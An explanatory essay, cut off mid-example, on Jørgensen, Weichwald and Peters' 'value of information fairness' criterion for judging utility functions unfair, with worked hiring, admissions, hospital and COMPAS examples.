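# Unfair utility functions: the fairness proposal of Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters

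## Why the authors look at the goal and not only at the decisions

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people and what would make those decisions fair. They include whom a firm hires, whom a university admits and how likely a court thinks a defendant is to reoffend. Most proposals place a condition on the decisions, for instance that a firm accept equal shares of two groups of applicants. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, start with the goal that the decisions serve. Under their criterion, value of information fairness, a goal is unfair if knowing a person's race, for example, would help a decision-maker achieve it even when all the legitimate facts about that person were already known.

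### Terms

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or parental leave, that should not count against anyone. Which characteristics are protected is a legal and moral question that has to be settled before the mathematics can be applied.

A policy is a rule that turns the available information about a person into a decision. "Hire everyone who scores above 70 on the test" is a policy, and so is a large statistical model whose output triggers a job offer. The usable decision inputs are the facts available when the decision is made, and a realizable policy uses only those. This restriction matters because an employer would most like to know how well an applicant will work, which becomes clear only after hiring.

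A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In the examples that Jørgensen and colleagues use, utility is the number of satisfied customers, the number of admitted students who graduate, or the accuracy of a predicted risk of reoffending. It need not be pleasure or public benefit. The utility function is separate from the policy. Two firms with the same application forms and software will hire different people if one counts sales and the other counts the quality of the work.

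The last of the basic tools is the causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. For a hiring decision, it might have an arrow from the quality of someone's work to customer satisfaction, and another from parental leave to the amount of work that person does in a year. It would have no arrow from parental leave to the application form, since the leave comes later. The form can still predict the leave because an applicant's age, for example, affects both. The graph shows this difference between influencing and predicting, which matters because much of the trouble with fairness rules comes from inputs that predict a protected attribute without being influenced by it. The graph is an aid to reasoning, though. Applying the proposal doesn't require a correct one, and the paper's experiments don't use one.

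### Why hiding the attribute is not enough

The simplest remedy for discrimination by a computer program is to delete the protected attribute from its data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), a critical survey of formal fairness definitions, grants that excluding protected characteristics can feel natural when the aim is equity.

Withholding the protected attribute from the program fails when other inputs act as proxies by carrying information about it. A home address can be a proxy for race, and a career gap can be a proxy for parenthood. A program that maximises a goal will give weight to any input that helps raise the expected value of that goal. If the protected attribute bears on the goal but is not among the inputs, every input that correlates with it also becomes useful as a clue to it. This can happen without any programmer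 intending it, even if the firm has never recorded the attribute.

Most of the proxies also carry legitimately useful information, which would be lost if they were deleted too. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of test scores in college admissions. An applicant's race might affect their earlier educational opportunities and, through them, their score, but the score is also partly a measure of how well prepared they are. A university that ignored everything correlated with race would have little information left on which to base its decisions. Some fairness rules instead require admissions decisions to be robust to the effect of race along such paths, but this creates other difficulties.

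### The employer and the parental leave

Jørgensen and colleagues open with a proxy problem of this kind. An employer wants as many satisfied customers as possible and has to choose whom to hire from application material alone. The number of customers a new employee satisfies depends on both how well and how much that person works, and someone on parental leave serves no customers. The application material does not state who will take leave, but it contains hints, and an employer with this goal does better by using them.

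Suppose that every applicant is equally good and satisfies ten customers a month, so that a full year yields 120 satisfied customers and a year with six months of leave yields 60. Suppose also that 40 per cent of applicants with a certain detail in their application will take this leave in their first year, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The expected yield is then 96 customers for an applicant with the detail and 114 for one without it. An employer who maximises satisfied customers will therefore always prefer the applicant without the detail, even though the two work equally well. The employer has no record of anyone's leave and has complied fully with fairness through unawareness.

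The employer's preference against applicants who will take leave comes from the goal, which counts leave against them, so better information would not remove it. The employer's current guess is crude, since most applicants with the telling detail will not take leave and lose out anyway. But with a perfect forecast and the same goal, the applicants who will take leave would count for 60 customers each with certainty, and the employer would turn them down more reliably than before. If the employer counted only the quality of the work and already knew that quality, learning about the leave would not improve any decision. Jørgensen and colleagues turn this contrast into their formal criterion.

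The employer in the story need not be malicious or mistaken about the facts, since a person on leave does serve fewer customers. Anyone who calls the employer's goal unfair must already believe that applicants should not lose out because of this. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters support that belief by citing Directive 2019/1158, the European Union's directive on work-life balance for parents and carers, which obliges member states to prohibit less favourable treatment of workers because they have applied for or taken parental leave. The hiring case extends the same idea to future leave, which the employer can only guess at. The directive supports the choice of protected attribute, but it contains nothing about utility functions, and a lawmaker could accept all of it and still prefer to regulate decisions.

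### Two reasons for changing the goal

Jørgensen and colleagues' first reason for changing the goal, rather than only forbidding unfair decisions, is that a constraint on decisions implicitly changes the goal anyway. They think it is better to make that change explicitly.

Suppose a firm forecasts a number of satisfied customers for each applicant and must, by rule, hire the same share of two groups. Its best option under the rule is to rank each group separately and hire from the top of each list. If the cut-offs are 90 customers for one group and 105 for the other, the firm hires exactly the people it would have hired with no rule, a single cut-off of 105, and a goal that credited 15 extra customers to everyone in the first group. But nobody chose that bonus. It resulted from the forecasts for that year's applicants and may change next year. If the firm had written the bonus into its goal,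 people could at least have asked whether 15 was the right amount and what it was meant to correct.

This seems to me-free arithmetic only for simple rules about group rates.

A rule translates neatly into a bonus only when it concerns group rates. A rule that bars the program from using certain inputs limits the information behind its decisions, and no bonus reproduces that limit. Constraints also have the advantage that an outsider can count acceptance rates, whereas inspecting a utility function requires access to the firm's software and some skill in reading it.

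When a program does have an explicit goal, though, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters argue that it is possible in principle to subtract a known amount of bias from that goal, because the utility function is written out and the variables are quantified. A hiring manager cannot correct what he or she is looking for in this way.

Jørgensen and colleagues describe their perspective as unique in the fairness literature. That is truer of their formal test than of their general interest in goals. *Learning to Be Fair*, for instance, also works through the utility function. Its example is a programme that pays for people's rides to court. If one demographic group lives farther away, equal spending on each group means fewer rides in total, and potentially more people penalised for missing court. Its method is to ask stakeholders how they would trade equal spending against court appearances, and then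 find the policy that maximises the utility they express. This takes the stakeholders' preferences as the standard, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues want a standard by which a goal can be judged unfair, whoever holds it.

### Intuitions as evidence

Second, the authors think the approach agrees better with intuitive judgments about concrete cases, so they argue largely by example. They set up a small model of hiring or admissions, work out which policy a given fairness rule leads to, and ask whether that policy looks fair.

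This approach relies on a method that philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls made familiar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One compares general principles with judgments about particular cases, revises whichever seems less secure where they clash, and continues until the two fit together. We have reason to doubt a principle if it condemns an obviously decent decision, but we can also drop a shaky judgment when it conflicts with a principle that explains many firm ones.

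The authors also apply the method to their own choices. In their college admissions example, they first treat graduation as the legitimate ground for admission. They then notice that, with less information about applicants, this could lead to a higher test threshold for the minority group, so they switch to the test score.

The strength of this second reason depends on whose intuitions count. The paper relies on the judgments of its three authors, and its experiments use simulated and recorded data rather than asking other people what seems fair. This hardly matters for the parental leave case, since many readers will agree and European law leans the same way. Admissions are more contested, and somebody who thinks a university should admit the applicants most likely to graduate would see no reason to make the switch. Jørgensen and colleagues' formal criterion also applies only to goals, so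 whether a policy is acceptable remains a matter of judgment.

### Authorship and publication

The proposal began as a student project. According to a University of Copenhagen staff notice, *Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, research assistant* (2022), Peters supervised Jørgensen's master's thesis on algorithmic fairness. Jørgensen graduated in June 2022, and the department hired him that September to write an article based on the thesis. He was to start a PhD in November, with Weichwald as primary supervisor and Peters as the second.

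The preprint came out on 2 June 2023 as *Unfair Utilities and First Steps Towards Improving Them*. A revision in March 2025 changed "Utilities" to "Utility Functions", and a fourth version, linked to the *Journal of Causal Inference*, followed on 1 December 2026. EconPapers, a bibliographic index for economics, places the article in the journal's volume 14, issue 1, of 2026, and had listed it by 17 November. The year in the article's identifier, jci-2025-0013, more likely reflects submission than publication, since De Gruyter Brill's contents list for the journal's 2025 volume does not include the article, and the first research article on that list has a number beginning with 2023. Peters sits on the journal's editorial board but took no part in the review, according to the paper's conflict-of-interest statement.

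According to the paper's contribution statement, Jørgensen conceived the initial idea and led the writing, while Weichwald and Peters contributed ideas, text, supervision and revisions. The view therefore shouldn't be credited to Peters alone, even though he is a senior figure in causal inference.

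## How the test for an unfair goal works

Jørgensen and colleagues take from decision theory a precise definition of when knowing something helps to achieve a goal. This definition lets them build a test from the contrast between counting satisfied customers and counting only the quality of the work.

### Value of information

A variable has value of information if the best policy that also sees it achieves strictly higher expected utility than the best policy without it. Let M stand for the facts that a policy already uses and S for the additional variable, and write B(M) for the highest expected utility that a policy using only M can achieve. Then S has value of information relative to M if

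$$B(M \cup \{S\}) > B(M).$$

The left side is the expected utility of the best policy that can use both M and S, and the right side is the expected utility of the best policy that uses M alone. The left side is never smaller, because a policy can ignore an input that doesn't help. It is larger only if learning S would sometimes change the decision for the better. For example, a weather forecast has no value of information for someone who would carry an umbrella regardless of the forecast.

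Ronald Howard defined value of information in 1966, in *Information Value Theory*, and analysts use it to work out how much a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used it instead to predict how a machine learning system would behave if its developers trained it to maximise a particular objective. They point out that a system for which race has value of information would use race if it gained access to it, for example through an unexpected correlation between race and one of its inputs.

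Jørgensen and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and so the grade. If the predictor already has the high school as an input, race has no value of information. If the university withholds the high school, race does have value of information, although the goal of predicting accurately hasn't changed. Whether race has value of information therefore depends on the inputs as well as the goal. To test the goal alone, they had to hold the inputs fixed.

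### Essential features

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters test a utility function by imagining a decision-maker who knows the essential features, F. These are the facts that would be legitimate grounds for the decision even if they correlated with the protected attribute. The utility function is VoI-fair if the protected attribute has no value of information relative to F, meaning that learning it would not increase the utility this decision-maker can expect.

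The situation is usually hypothetical, since an employer can't observe the quality of work that an applicant has not yet done. Imagining it is useful because a protected attribute can help a decision-maker for an innocent reason. A university that wants able students might use an applicant's background to interpret a misleading grade. If it knew the applicant's ability, it wouldn't need the background for this. But the employer who counts customers would still have a use for knowing about leave.

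Deciding which facts are essential is a moral judgment. One rule of thumb is to consider whether a fact would be a legitimate basis for the decision even if it were substantially correlated with the protected attribute. Quality of work plausibly meets this standard, since an employer may prefer better workers even if parents and other applicants differ in quality. Working hours do not meet it if one thinks that nobody should lose out by taking leave. The other rule is to reconsider which facts are essential if the resulting decisions seem unfair, as Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters did when they replaced graduation with the test score in their admissions example.

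This choice can change the verdict. An employer who declared working hours essential could keep the goal of satisfied customers and pass the test. If someone else thinks only quality should count, the formula makes the source of the disagreement clear but cannot settle it.

### The parental leave test in numbers

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an applicant's quality of work is either 0.8 or 1.2, and weekly hours, averaged over the year, are 40 without parental leave and 20 with it. The four combinations are equally likely. Hiring an applicant yields quality times hours, minus a cost of 30, and rejecting one yields nothing.

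| Quality | Takes leave | Hours | Utility if hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No | 40 | 2 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 20 | −14 |
| 1.2 | No | 40 | 18 |
| 1.2 | Yes | 20 | −6 |

An employer who knows only the quality should reject the weaker workers, who yield −6 on average, and hire the better ones, who yield 6. Half of the applicants are better workers, so this earns 3 per applicant. An employer who also knows about the leave will hire only the people in the first and third rows, which earns (2 + 18) / 4 = 5 per applicant. The extra 2 comes from turning away good workers who will take leave and hiring weaker ones who won't. Leave therefore has value of information even when the quality is known, so the goal fails the test if quality is the only essential feature.

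Whether the goal passes the test can depend on the hiring cost. In their own version of the example, Jørgensen and colleagues leave out the cost, so each person hired adds quality times hours to the utility. If quality and hours are always positive, every hire raises the utility, the best policy is to hire everybody, and knowing about the leave changes nothing. The goal then passes, although it still counts people on leave for less. With the numbers in the table, it fails for any cost between 16 and 48 and passes for any other. Most real employers have to be selective, because they pay wages or have a limited number of places, so the verdict Jørgensen and colleagues reach on the employer is reasonable. But that verdict applies to a goal in particular circumstances, and the formula for the utility isn't always enough to reach it.

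### Reading the graph

In some cases a causal graph can replace the calculation. This requires d-separation, a rule for working out from the arrows whether one variable can still carry information about another once certain facts are known. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on the causal inference blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, explains the rule in terms of paths. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Information can travel along a path unless something blocks it.

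Knowing a variable in the middle of a path usually blocks the path. For example, parental leave affects hours and hours affect the number of satisfied customers, so leave helps to predict that number, but not once the hours are known. Knowing a common cause has the same effect. If an applicant's age affects both leave and a detail on the application form, and nothing else connects the two, the detail doesn't help to predict leave once age is known.

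By contrast, a path between two causes of a common effect is closed until someone learns the effect or a consequence of it. Suppose that test scores and recommendations are unrelated among applicants in general, and that a firm interviews the applicants who scored well or came with a recommendation. Among the people interviewed, anyone with a low score must have had a recommendation, so the two are now related. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is closed.

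To apply this to a goal, one redraws the graph so that only the essential features have arrows into the decision. If knowing those features closes every path from the protected attribute to the utility, the goal is VoI-fair (Proposition 3.5). In the parental leave graph, the path from leave through hours to customers stays open because hours are not an essential feature. A goal that counted only quality would have no arrow from hours to utility, so the path would disappear.

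Corollary 3.6 gives a simpler rule. A utility function that depends only on the decision and the essential features is always VoI-fair. Any route from the protected attribute to the utility would have to pass through a fact that the decision-maker already knows, or through the decision, which in the redrawn graph depends only on such facts. Using this rule doesn't require knowing the rest of the graph.

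A goal can be fair even if its graph has an open path. The path means that the protected attribute may carry information about the utility, but this information need not change the best decision. For example, the employer with no hiring costs passes the test, although it has the same graph as the employer in the table, including the open path through hours. A goal may also pass because it contains a correction that exactly cancels the attribute's influence, as some of the paper's repaired goals do. The graphical condition is therefore sufficient for fairness but not necessary.

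A better rule for reading the arrows would not remove this gap. Earlier researchers had shown that closed paths rule out value of information. Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof of the converse, that whenever the relevant path is open, some set of numbers compatible with the graph gives the variable value of information. Jørgensen and colleagues restate this result as Proposition 3.4. When the path is open, the graph therefore cannot settle the question, and one has to compare the two maximums by calculation or with data.

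### Two neighbouring uses of the same tools

The earlier paper *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) also applied value of information to fairness, studying when the best available predictor widens a gap between groups. In one of its examples, 80 per cent of male applicants have a maths degree and 20 per cent a statistics degree, while the shares are reversed for women. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51 per cent of the time and statisticians 49 per cent, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. If the predictor must answer "pass" or "fail" and its goal is to be right as often as possible, it should predict a pass for every mathematician and a fail for every statistician, which makes the gap in predicted passes between men and women 60 points. If it instead gives a probability and the goal is to minimise the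 squared error, the gap stays at 1.2 points.

Both of these goals are VoI-fair if the degree is the essential feature, because knowing gender doesn't help achieve either one once the degree is known. A goal fails the test when knowing the protected attribute would help achieve it, so a goal that widens a gap between groups can still pass.

A closely related graphical condition appears outside fairness research, in *Invariant Policy Learning* by Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021). They looked for policies that still work when the environment changes, for instance when data on drug doses come from different continents. They call a set of inputs d-invariant if those inputs d-separate the environment from the reward in a graph where only those inputs feed the decision. Replacing the environment with the protected attribute and the reward with utility gives the condition in Proposition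 3.5. Jørgensen and colleagues briefly mention the connection, and Peters is an author of both papers. Saengkyongam and colleagues take the reward as given and search for suitable inputs, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues take the essential features as given and search for a suitable goal.

### From a fair goal to a policy

Even with a fair goal, decisions must be based on the information that is available. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters define a VoI-fair policy as a realizable policy that maximises a VoI-fair utility function and in which each input has value of information relative to the other inputs.

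Without that restriction, a fair goal could permit arbitrary discrimination. Suppose a university knows only which of two groups each applicant belongs to. Average ability is zero in both groups, and admitting someone adds that person's ability to the utility. The goal depends only on ability and the decision, so it passes the test with ability as the essential feature. But each applicant's expected contribution is zero, so every policy has the same expected utility, including admitting all of one group and none of the other. The restriction excludes this policy because using group membership doesn't increase expected utility. The university may still admit everyone, admit no one or hold a lottery that ignores the group.

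The same restriction applies to inputs that merely correlate with a protected attribute, so a firm can't use home addresses to break ties when the addresses are of no use to it. The restriction never reduces the achievable utility, because one can start with the inputs of an optimal policy and remove those that add nothing, one at a time, until every remaining input helps.

### When a fair goal requires the protected attribute

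The restriction does not ban the protected attribute itself. In a college admissions example, Jørgensen and colleagues suppose that ability has the same distribution in two equally large groups, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person's grade is their ability plus αS, where S is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and α is the size of the bias. The university sees each person's grade and group. Its utility is the ability of the people it admits, and ability is the essential feature, so the goal is VoI-fair.

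The best policy is to subtract the bias and admit everyone for whom grade − αS is at least 0. The subtraction gives each applicant's exact ability, but it requires knowing the applicant's group. Suppose α = 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration. An applicant from the favoured group with an ability of −0.2 has a grade of 0.3, while one from the other group with an ability of 0.2 has a grade of −0.3. A university that ignored the group would do best to admit everyone with a grade of at least 0, so it would admit only the less able of these two applicants. It would admit about 69 per cent of the favoured group and 31 per cent of the other. Correcting for the bias admits half of each group and raises the expected utility per applicant from about 0.35 to 0.40.

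So the protected attribute has value of information relative to the grade, but none relative to ability. This is why Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters run their test with the essential features known. If they ran it with the information the university actually has, the test would classify a goal that rewards only ability as unfair, and fairness through unawareness would leave the bias in place.

The correction depends on knowing α, which cannot be determined from grades alone. With α = 0.5, the average grades of the two groups differ by one point, but a real difference in ability could produce the same gap. A university would need other evidence of ability, such as how its students performed after admission, to tell how much of the gap to remove.

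## How an unfair goal is repaired, and what the experiments showed

Many goals could replace one that fails the test. A goal that gives every decision the same value would pass, because no information can help to achieve it, but it would give an employer no reason to choose one applicant over another. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore look for a fair goal that stays as close as possible to the original.

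### The closest fair goal

Their Definition 4.2 says what "close" means. Let v be the original utility function and v′ a VoI-fair candidate to replace it. For each person and decision, one squares the difference between the two utilities, and then averages these squares under some realizable policy π. Nobody knows yet which policy the new goal will lead to, so the definition uses the one that makes the average largest. The replacement is the candidate for which this worst case is smallest:

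$$\tilde{v} \in \underset{v' \text{ VoI-fair}}{\arg\min}\; \sup_{\pi \text{ realizable}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(v - v')^2\big].$$

In a hiring problem where rejecting someone has zero value under both goals, the goals can differ only over people who are hired. The worst case is then the policy of hiring everyone, so the definition amounts to comparing the two goals across all applicants.

For the employer who counts satisfied customers, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters suggest repairing the utility by hand. They replace working hours W with leave-adjusted hours, W − E(W | S), which are a person's hours minus the average for people with the same leave status. The utility of a hire becomes quality times adjusted hours. If people on leave work 20 hours a week on average, someone on leave who works 22 has two adjusted hours.

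This goal passes the test, but it can remove the value of quality along with the penalty on leave. Adjusted hours average zero both for people who take leave and for people who don't. If hours and quality are independent among people with the same leave status, every hire has an expected value of zero, so a good worker is worth no more than a poor one. Adding the overall average of hours back in avoids this, though the paper's formula doesn't include that step. In the invented example from the previous section, that average is 30 and hiring costs 30, so a worker of quality 0.8 yields 24 − 30 = −6 and one of quality 1.2 yields 36 − 30 = 6, with or without leave. An employer earns 3 per applicant whether it knows only the quality or also knows about the leave.

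The 2023 version of the paper used a blunter repair that dropped hours from the goal. By Corollary 3.6, such a goal passes without any calculation. In the invented example, the two repairs have the same effect because leave completely determines hours. In a real firm they would differ, because adjusted hours still reward people who work long hours for reasons unrelated to leave.

Neither repair is the closest fair goal in the sense of Definition 4.2. The table compares the value of a hire under three goals, again using the invented numbers and assuming that a rejection always has a value of zero.

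| Quality | Takes leave | Original goal | Adjusted hours, average added back | Closest fair goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No | 2 | −6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Yes | −14 | −6 | −14 |
| 1.2 | No | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| 1.2 | Yes | −6 | 6 | 0 |

The closest fair goal changes only two of the four values, and its average squared difference from the original is 10, compared with 104 for the adjusted hours. It counts as fair because an employer who knows each applicant's quality can hire all the better workers and reject all the weaker ones, and learning about leave would never improve on that. But real employers don't know quality in advance. If an application gives a clue about leave but none about quality, the employer should reject anyone whose chance of taking leave is above 50 per cent under the original goal, or above about 56 per cent under the closest fair goal, so most of the original problem remains.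 Under the adjusted-hours goal, the clue would not affect the decision.

In their examples, Jørgensen and colleagues search only within a simple family of goals, such as weighted sums of a few variables, which they explain can make the closest one easier to find. The leave example suggests that this restriction can also exclude goals that only just pass the test, so whoever chooses the family strongly influences what the repair achieves.

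### A biased evaluation of medical staff

The paper's most detailed worked example of a repair is about a hospital that wants to hire people who will do well in their first-year performance evaluation. The evaluation combines the recovery rate of a person's patients, M, with a rating by colleagues, N. The hospital knows neither when it hires, but it does know each applicant's medical qualifications, how much the interviewers liked them, and which of two groups they belong to (S = 1 or S = −1). Qualifications predict the recovery rate, and how much the interviewers liked an applicant predicts the colleagues' rating.

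Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters assume that interviewers and colleagues share an unwanted bias towards the first group, and treat the recovery rate as the only essential feature. In one of their simulations, the performance evaluation is 5N + 6M. Group membership shifts the interviewers' liking by one point, up or down, and this shift grows to three points in the colleagues' rating. Because the evaluation multiplies the rating by five, it contains a bias of 15S. Even a hospital that predicted the evaluations perfectly would carry this bias into its hiring.

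Subtracting it gives the goal −15S + 5N + 6M, which passes the test. The hospital's best policy is then to correct each applicant's likeability score by one point before combining it with their qualifications. The groups also differ in qualifications, and hence in recovery rates, but the repair does not correct for that difference because recovery rate is a legitimate ground for hiring.

Among weighted sums of S, N and M, however, the closest fair goal is −15S + 5N + 7.48M. The weight on M, the recovery rate, rises because recovery rates are correlated with group membership, so giving M more weight after subtracting 15S brings the new goal nearer to the old one. The increase is 5 × cov(N, M) / var(M) = 5 × 24 / 81, or about 1.48.

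This increase restores nearly four fifths of the advantage that simple subtraction takes from the first group, although it does so through recovery rates, which are a legitimate ground. In the simulation's units, the average recovery rate is 8 in the first group and −8 in the second, and the original evaluation puts the first group 126 points ahead on average. Simple subtraction cuts the lead to 96, all of it due to recovery rates, and the closest fair goal raises it to about 120. Simple subtraction is the better choice for someone who wants to remove the bias and change nothing else.

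Jørgensen and colleagues tested whether a hospital could find these weights from its own records by simulating 10,000 applicants at a time, with outcomes recorded only for those hired. Because the hired applicants were better qualified and better liked than the rest, the researchers randomly discarded some of them so that those who remained resembled the whole pool. They then looked for the weights closest to the original goal, increasing the penalty for unfairness until group membership had only a negligible influence.

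Over 1,000 repetitions, the average estimates were −14.98, 5.00 and 7.48, almost exactly the theoretical values. Individual estimates of the correction for group membership varied more, with the middle 90 per cent between −16.98 and −13.03. A second set of parameters, for which the correct weights were −48, 2 and 4.06, gave equally accurate averages.

These results show that the procedure works when its assumptions hold. The simulated relationships were linear, as the procedure requires, and every applicant had at least a 10 per cent chance of being hired. A hospital that never hires applicants below a certain grade has no outcomes for them, and discarding other records can't supply any.

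### Simulated college admissions

In the hospital example, the bias was part of the goal from the start. The paper's admissions experiment begins with a goal that many people would think fair. A university wants as many of its admitted students as possible to graduate. There are 100,000 simulated applicants, a third of them from a disadvantaged minority, and the university admits half. It knows each applicant's group, mathematics test score and resume score. About 30 per cent of all applicants would graduate if admitted.

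An underlying factor raises both an applicant's scores and their chance of graduating, but minority applicants score modestly lower on the test and much lower on the resume. When two applicants have the same scores on both, the minority applicant is more likely to graduate, because those scores indicate a higher underlying factor. If the university has no resumes, the minority applicant is less likely to graduate than a majority applicant with the same test score, because the minority applicant tends to have a weaker resume, which in this model goes with a lower chance of graduating. To maximise graduations, the university would then have to demand a higher test score from minority applicants.

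Jørgensen and colleagues made the test score the essential feature instead of graduation because of this higher threshold. The university's goal passes the fairness test when graduation is the essential feature, whether or not the university has resumes, but fails when the test score is, because group membership helps predict graduation among applicants with the same score.

To repair the unfair goal, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters added a term wS, where S is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, and adjusted w until knowing the group no longer helped a university that already knew the test scores. The resulting term was −0.070S, so admitting a majority applicant counts for 0.070 of a graduate less than before. The term changes decisions only for applicants near the cut-off, so its size is roughly the difference in graduation chances between majority and minority applicants whose test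 scores are at the cut-off.

In the simulation that Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters report in detail, the university had 97 fewer graduates overall but 394 more from the minority. Averaged over 100 simulations, it admitted 2,089 more minority applicants and 426 more minority students graduated, while the total number of graduates fell by 76. Since the number of places is fixed, the additional minority students displaced as many majority applicants. About 502 of those displaced, or 24 per cent, would have graduated, compared with about 20 per cent of the students who replaced them. Even a lottery would produce about 15,000 graduates from this pool, so the loss of 76 is at most about half a per cent.

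The small loss partly reflects how Jørgensen and colleagues built the simulation. They claim more generally that they need only decide which feature is essential, and the test then determines the size of the adjustment. Nilforoshan and colleagues had already proposed a term of this kind in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences* (2022), but treated its size as an arbitrary constant that balances graduation against diversity. The approach in *Learning to Be Fair* would set the size by asking stakeholders how many graduates they would give up.

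The right offset also depends on the applicant pool and the number of places. If the university admitted a tenth of its applicants, the cut-off would move and the right offset might too, so the university may need to recalculate it every year. Calculating it even once is difficult, because the researchers used data from a simulated university that admitted everyone, and they acknowledge that real universities may have no comparable data.

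The reason for the repair also doesn't match the reported case. The university sets a higher threshold for minority applicants only when it has no resumes. In the reported results it has them, and the original goal already leads it to favour the minority applicant when two people have the same scores. The offset adds to that preference. One can defend this by arguing that the fairness of a goal shouldn't depend on which documents are available, but the intuition that prompted the repair doesn't directly support it here.

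### Predicting reoffending with the COMPAS data

For an experiment on real data, Jørgensen and colleagues used records of criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica published the records, and researchers often test fairness methods on them. The version used here has 6,907 rows and eight features, according to Fairness.jl's *Fairness Datasets*. Jørgensen and colleagues kept only the two largest racial groups, labelled African-American and Caucasian in the data.

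The outcome is whether a defendant reoffended within two years. Reoffending here means being accused of a crime in that time, according to the documentation of AIF360, a software library for measuring bias. A difference between groups in this outcome may therefore partly reflect whom the police arrest.

The decision in this experiment is a predicted risk of reoffending between 0 and 1, and the original goal is accuracy. Accuracy is measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 otherwise), so a lower score is better. Race is the protected attribute, and the only essential feature is the charge degree (misdemeanour or felony). The model could also use age, sex, race, the number of prior offences and the COMPAS score itself. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters accept the use of that controversial score because, under a fair goal,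 a model can use even an unfair-looking input in an acceptable way.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters first used half of the data to train one model on charge degree alone and another on charge degree and race, then compared the two on the other half. The model that included race was more accurate (p = 0.003), so accuracy fails the test as a goal. This is unsurprising, because charge degree has only two possible values and leaves most of the variation in reoffending unexplained. Adding almost any characteristic associated with reoffending would improve the predictions.

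The repaired goal adds a penalty of λ times the predicted risk whenever the defendant is African-American. The researchers chose λ so that race would be as little help as possible to someone who already knew the charge degree. Across 20 random splits of the data, the chosen λ averaged 0.27 and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The table shows the average results for models that used all the inputs.

| | Original goal | Repaired goal |
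|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted risk, African-American defendants | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Mean predicted risk, Caucasian defendants | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.205 | 0.215 |

Predicting the average risk for every defendant would give a Brier score of 0.250, so the repair loses a little over a fifth of the original model's improvement over that baseline.

A short calculation shows what the penalty does to each prediction. Suppose that, given everything the model knows, an African-American defendant has a probability p of reoffending. The expected loss from predicting a risk D is

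$$(D - p)^2 + p(1 - p) + \lambda D,$$

which is smallest at D = p − λ/2. With λ = 0.27, the best prediction is therefore p − 0.135, or as near to zero as the model can go when p is smaller than that. The repair takes the same 0.135 off the predicted risk of almost every African-American defendant and leaves the other predictions alone. This would bring the average down from 0.56 to about 0.425. The reported 0.44 is slightly higher, partly because predictions can't fall below zero.

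The same formula explains how the test sets λ. For race to be no help to someone who knows the charge degree, the best prediction for each charge degree must be the same for both groups. Half of λ must therefore match the gap in recorded reoffending between African-American and Caucasian defendants with the same charge degree. The gap differs between the two charge degrees, so a single λ can't match both exactly, but the two groups' average predictions end up close to equal within each charge degree. In this experiment, repairing the goal has much the same effect as a familiar kind of fairness constraint on the predictions.

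The repair also changes what the output means. If a Caucasian and an African-American defendant each have a 50 per cent chance of reoffending, the first receives a prediction of 0.50 and the second 0.365. A judge who read both numbers as probabilities would underestimate the African-American defendant's risk, at least as recorded in the data. The repaired number makes more sense as a deliberately corrected score for deciding how to treat someone.

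Whether the correction is the right size depends heavily on treating charge degree as the only essential feature. Many people would say that a court may also consider prior offences. If the number of prior offences were essential too, the test would compare defendants with the same charge degree and record. If African-American defendants have longer records on average, those records would account for part of the gap, λ would probably be smaller, and their predicted risks would fall by less. If the records explained the whole gap, accuracy would pass the test and need no repair.

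The argument against treating prior offences as essential is that the records may be biased. People in more heavily policed neighbourhoods can acquire longer records for the same behaviour. The documentation of mlr3fairness, a software package for auditing models, reproduces the COMPAS data partly to warn about problems in such datasets, and lists measurement bias that differs between groups as an important concern. A court with this concern can still use prior offences as an input without treating them as essential, as the experiment does. The offset is the same for nearly everyone in a group, so if a longer record gives one African-American defendant a higher predicted risk than another, it will still do so after the repair.

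## Where the proposal disagrees with other fairness rules, and where it falls short

In the COMPAS experiment, the repaired goal had much the same effect as an ordinary fairness constraint, but in other cases the two approaches lead to very different decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues construct small hiring and admissions problems in which a well-known fairness rule produces a policy that few people would call fair, and they compare that policy with the one their proposal recommends. Some of these problems also raise difficulties for their proposal.

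### Equalized odds

Equalized odds requires that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a favourable decision, regardless of group. If the true outcome in admissions is ability, equally able applicants from two groups must be equally likely to get in.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this rule to a university that discriminates blatantly. Its utility rises by 0.5 for every member of one group it admits and falls by 0.5 for every member of the other, regardless of ability. The groups are the same size and both have an average ability of 0, but the variance in ability is 1 in the favoured group and 2 in the other. The university can observe both ability and group membership.

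Suppose a regulator imposes equalized odds and leaves the goal alone. The university may no longer use group membership, so ability becomes useful as a clue to it. Its best policy is to admit applicants at every level of ability a where the favoured group is more common:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-a^2/2} \;>\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi}}\,e^{-a^2/4}.$$

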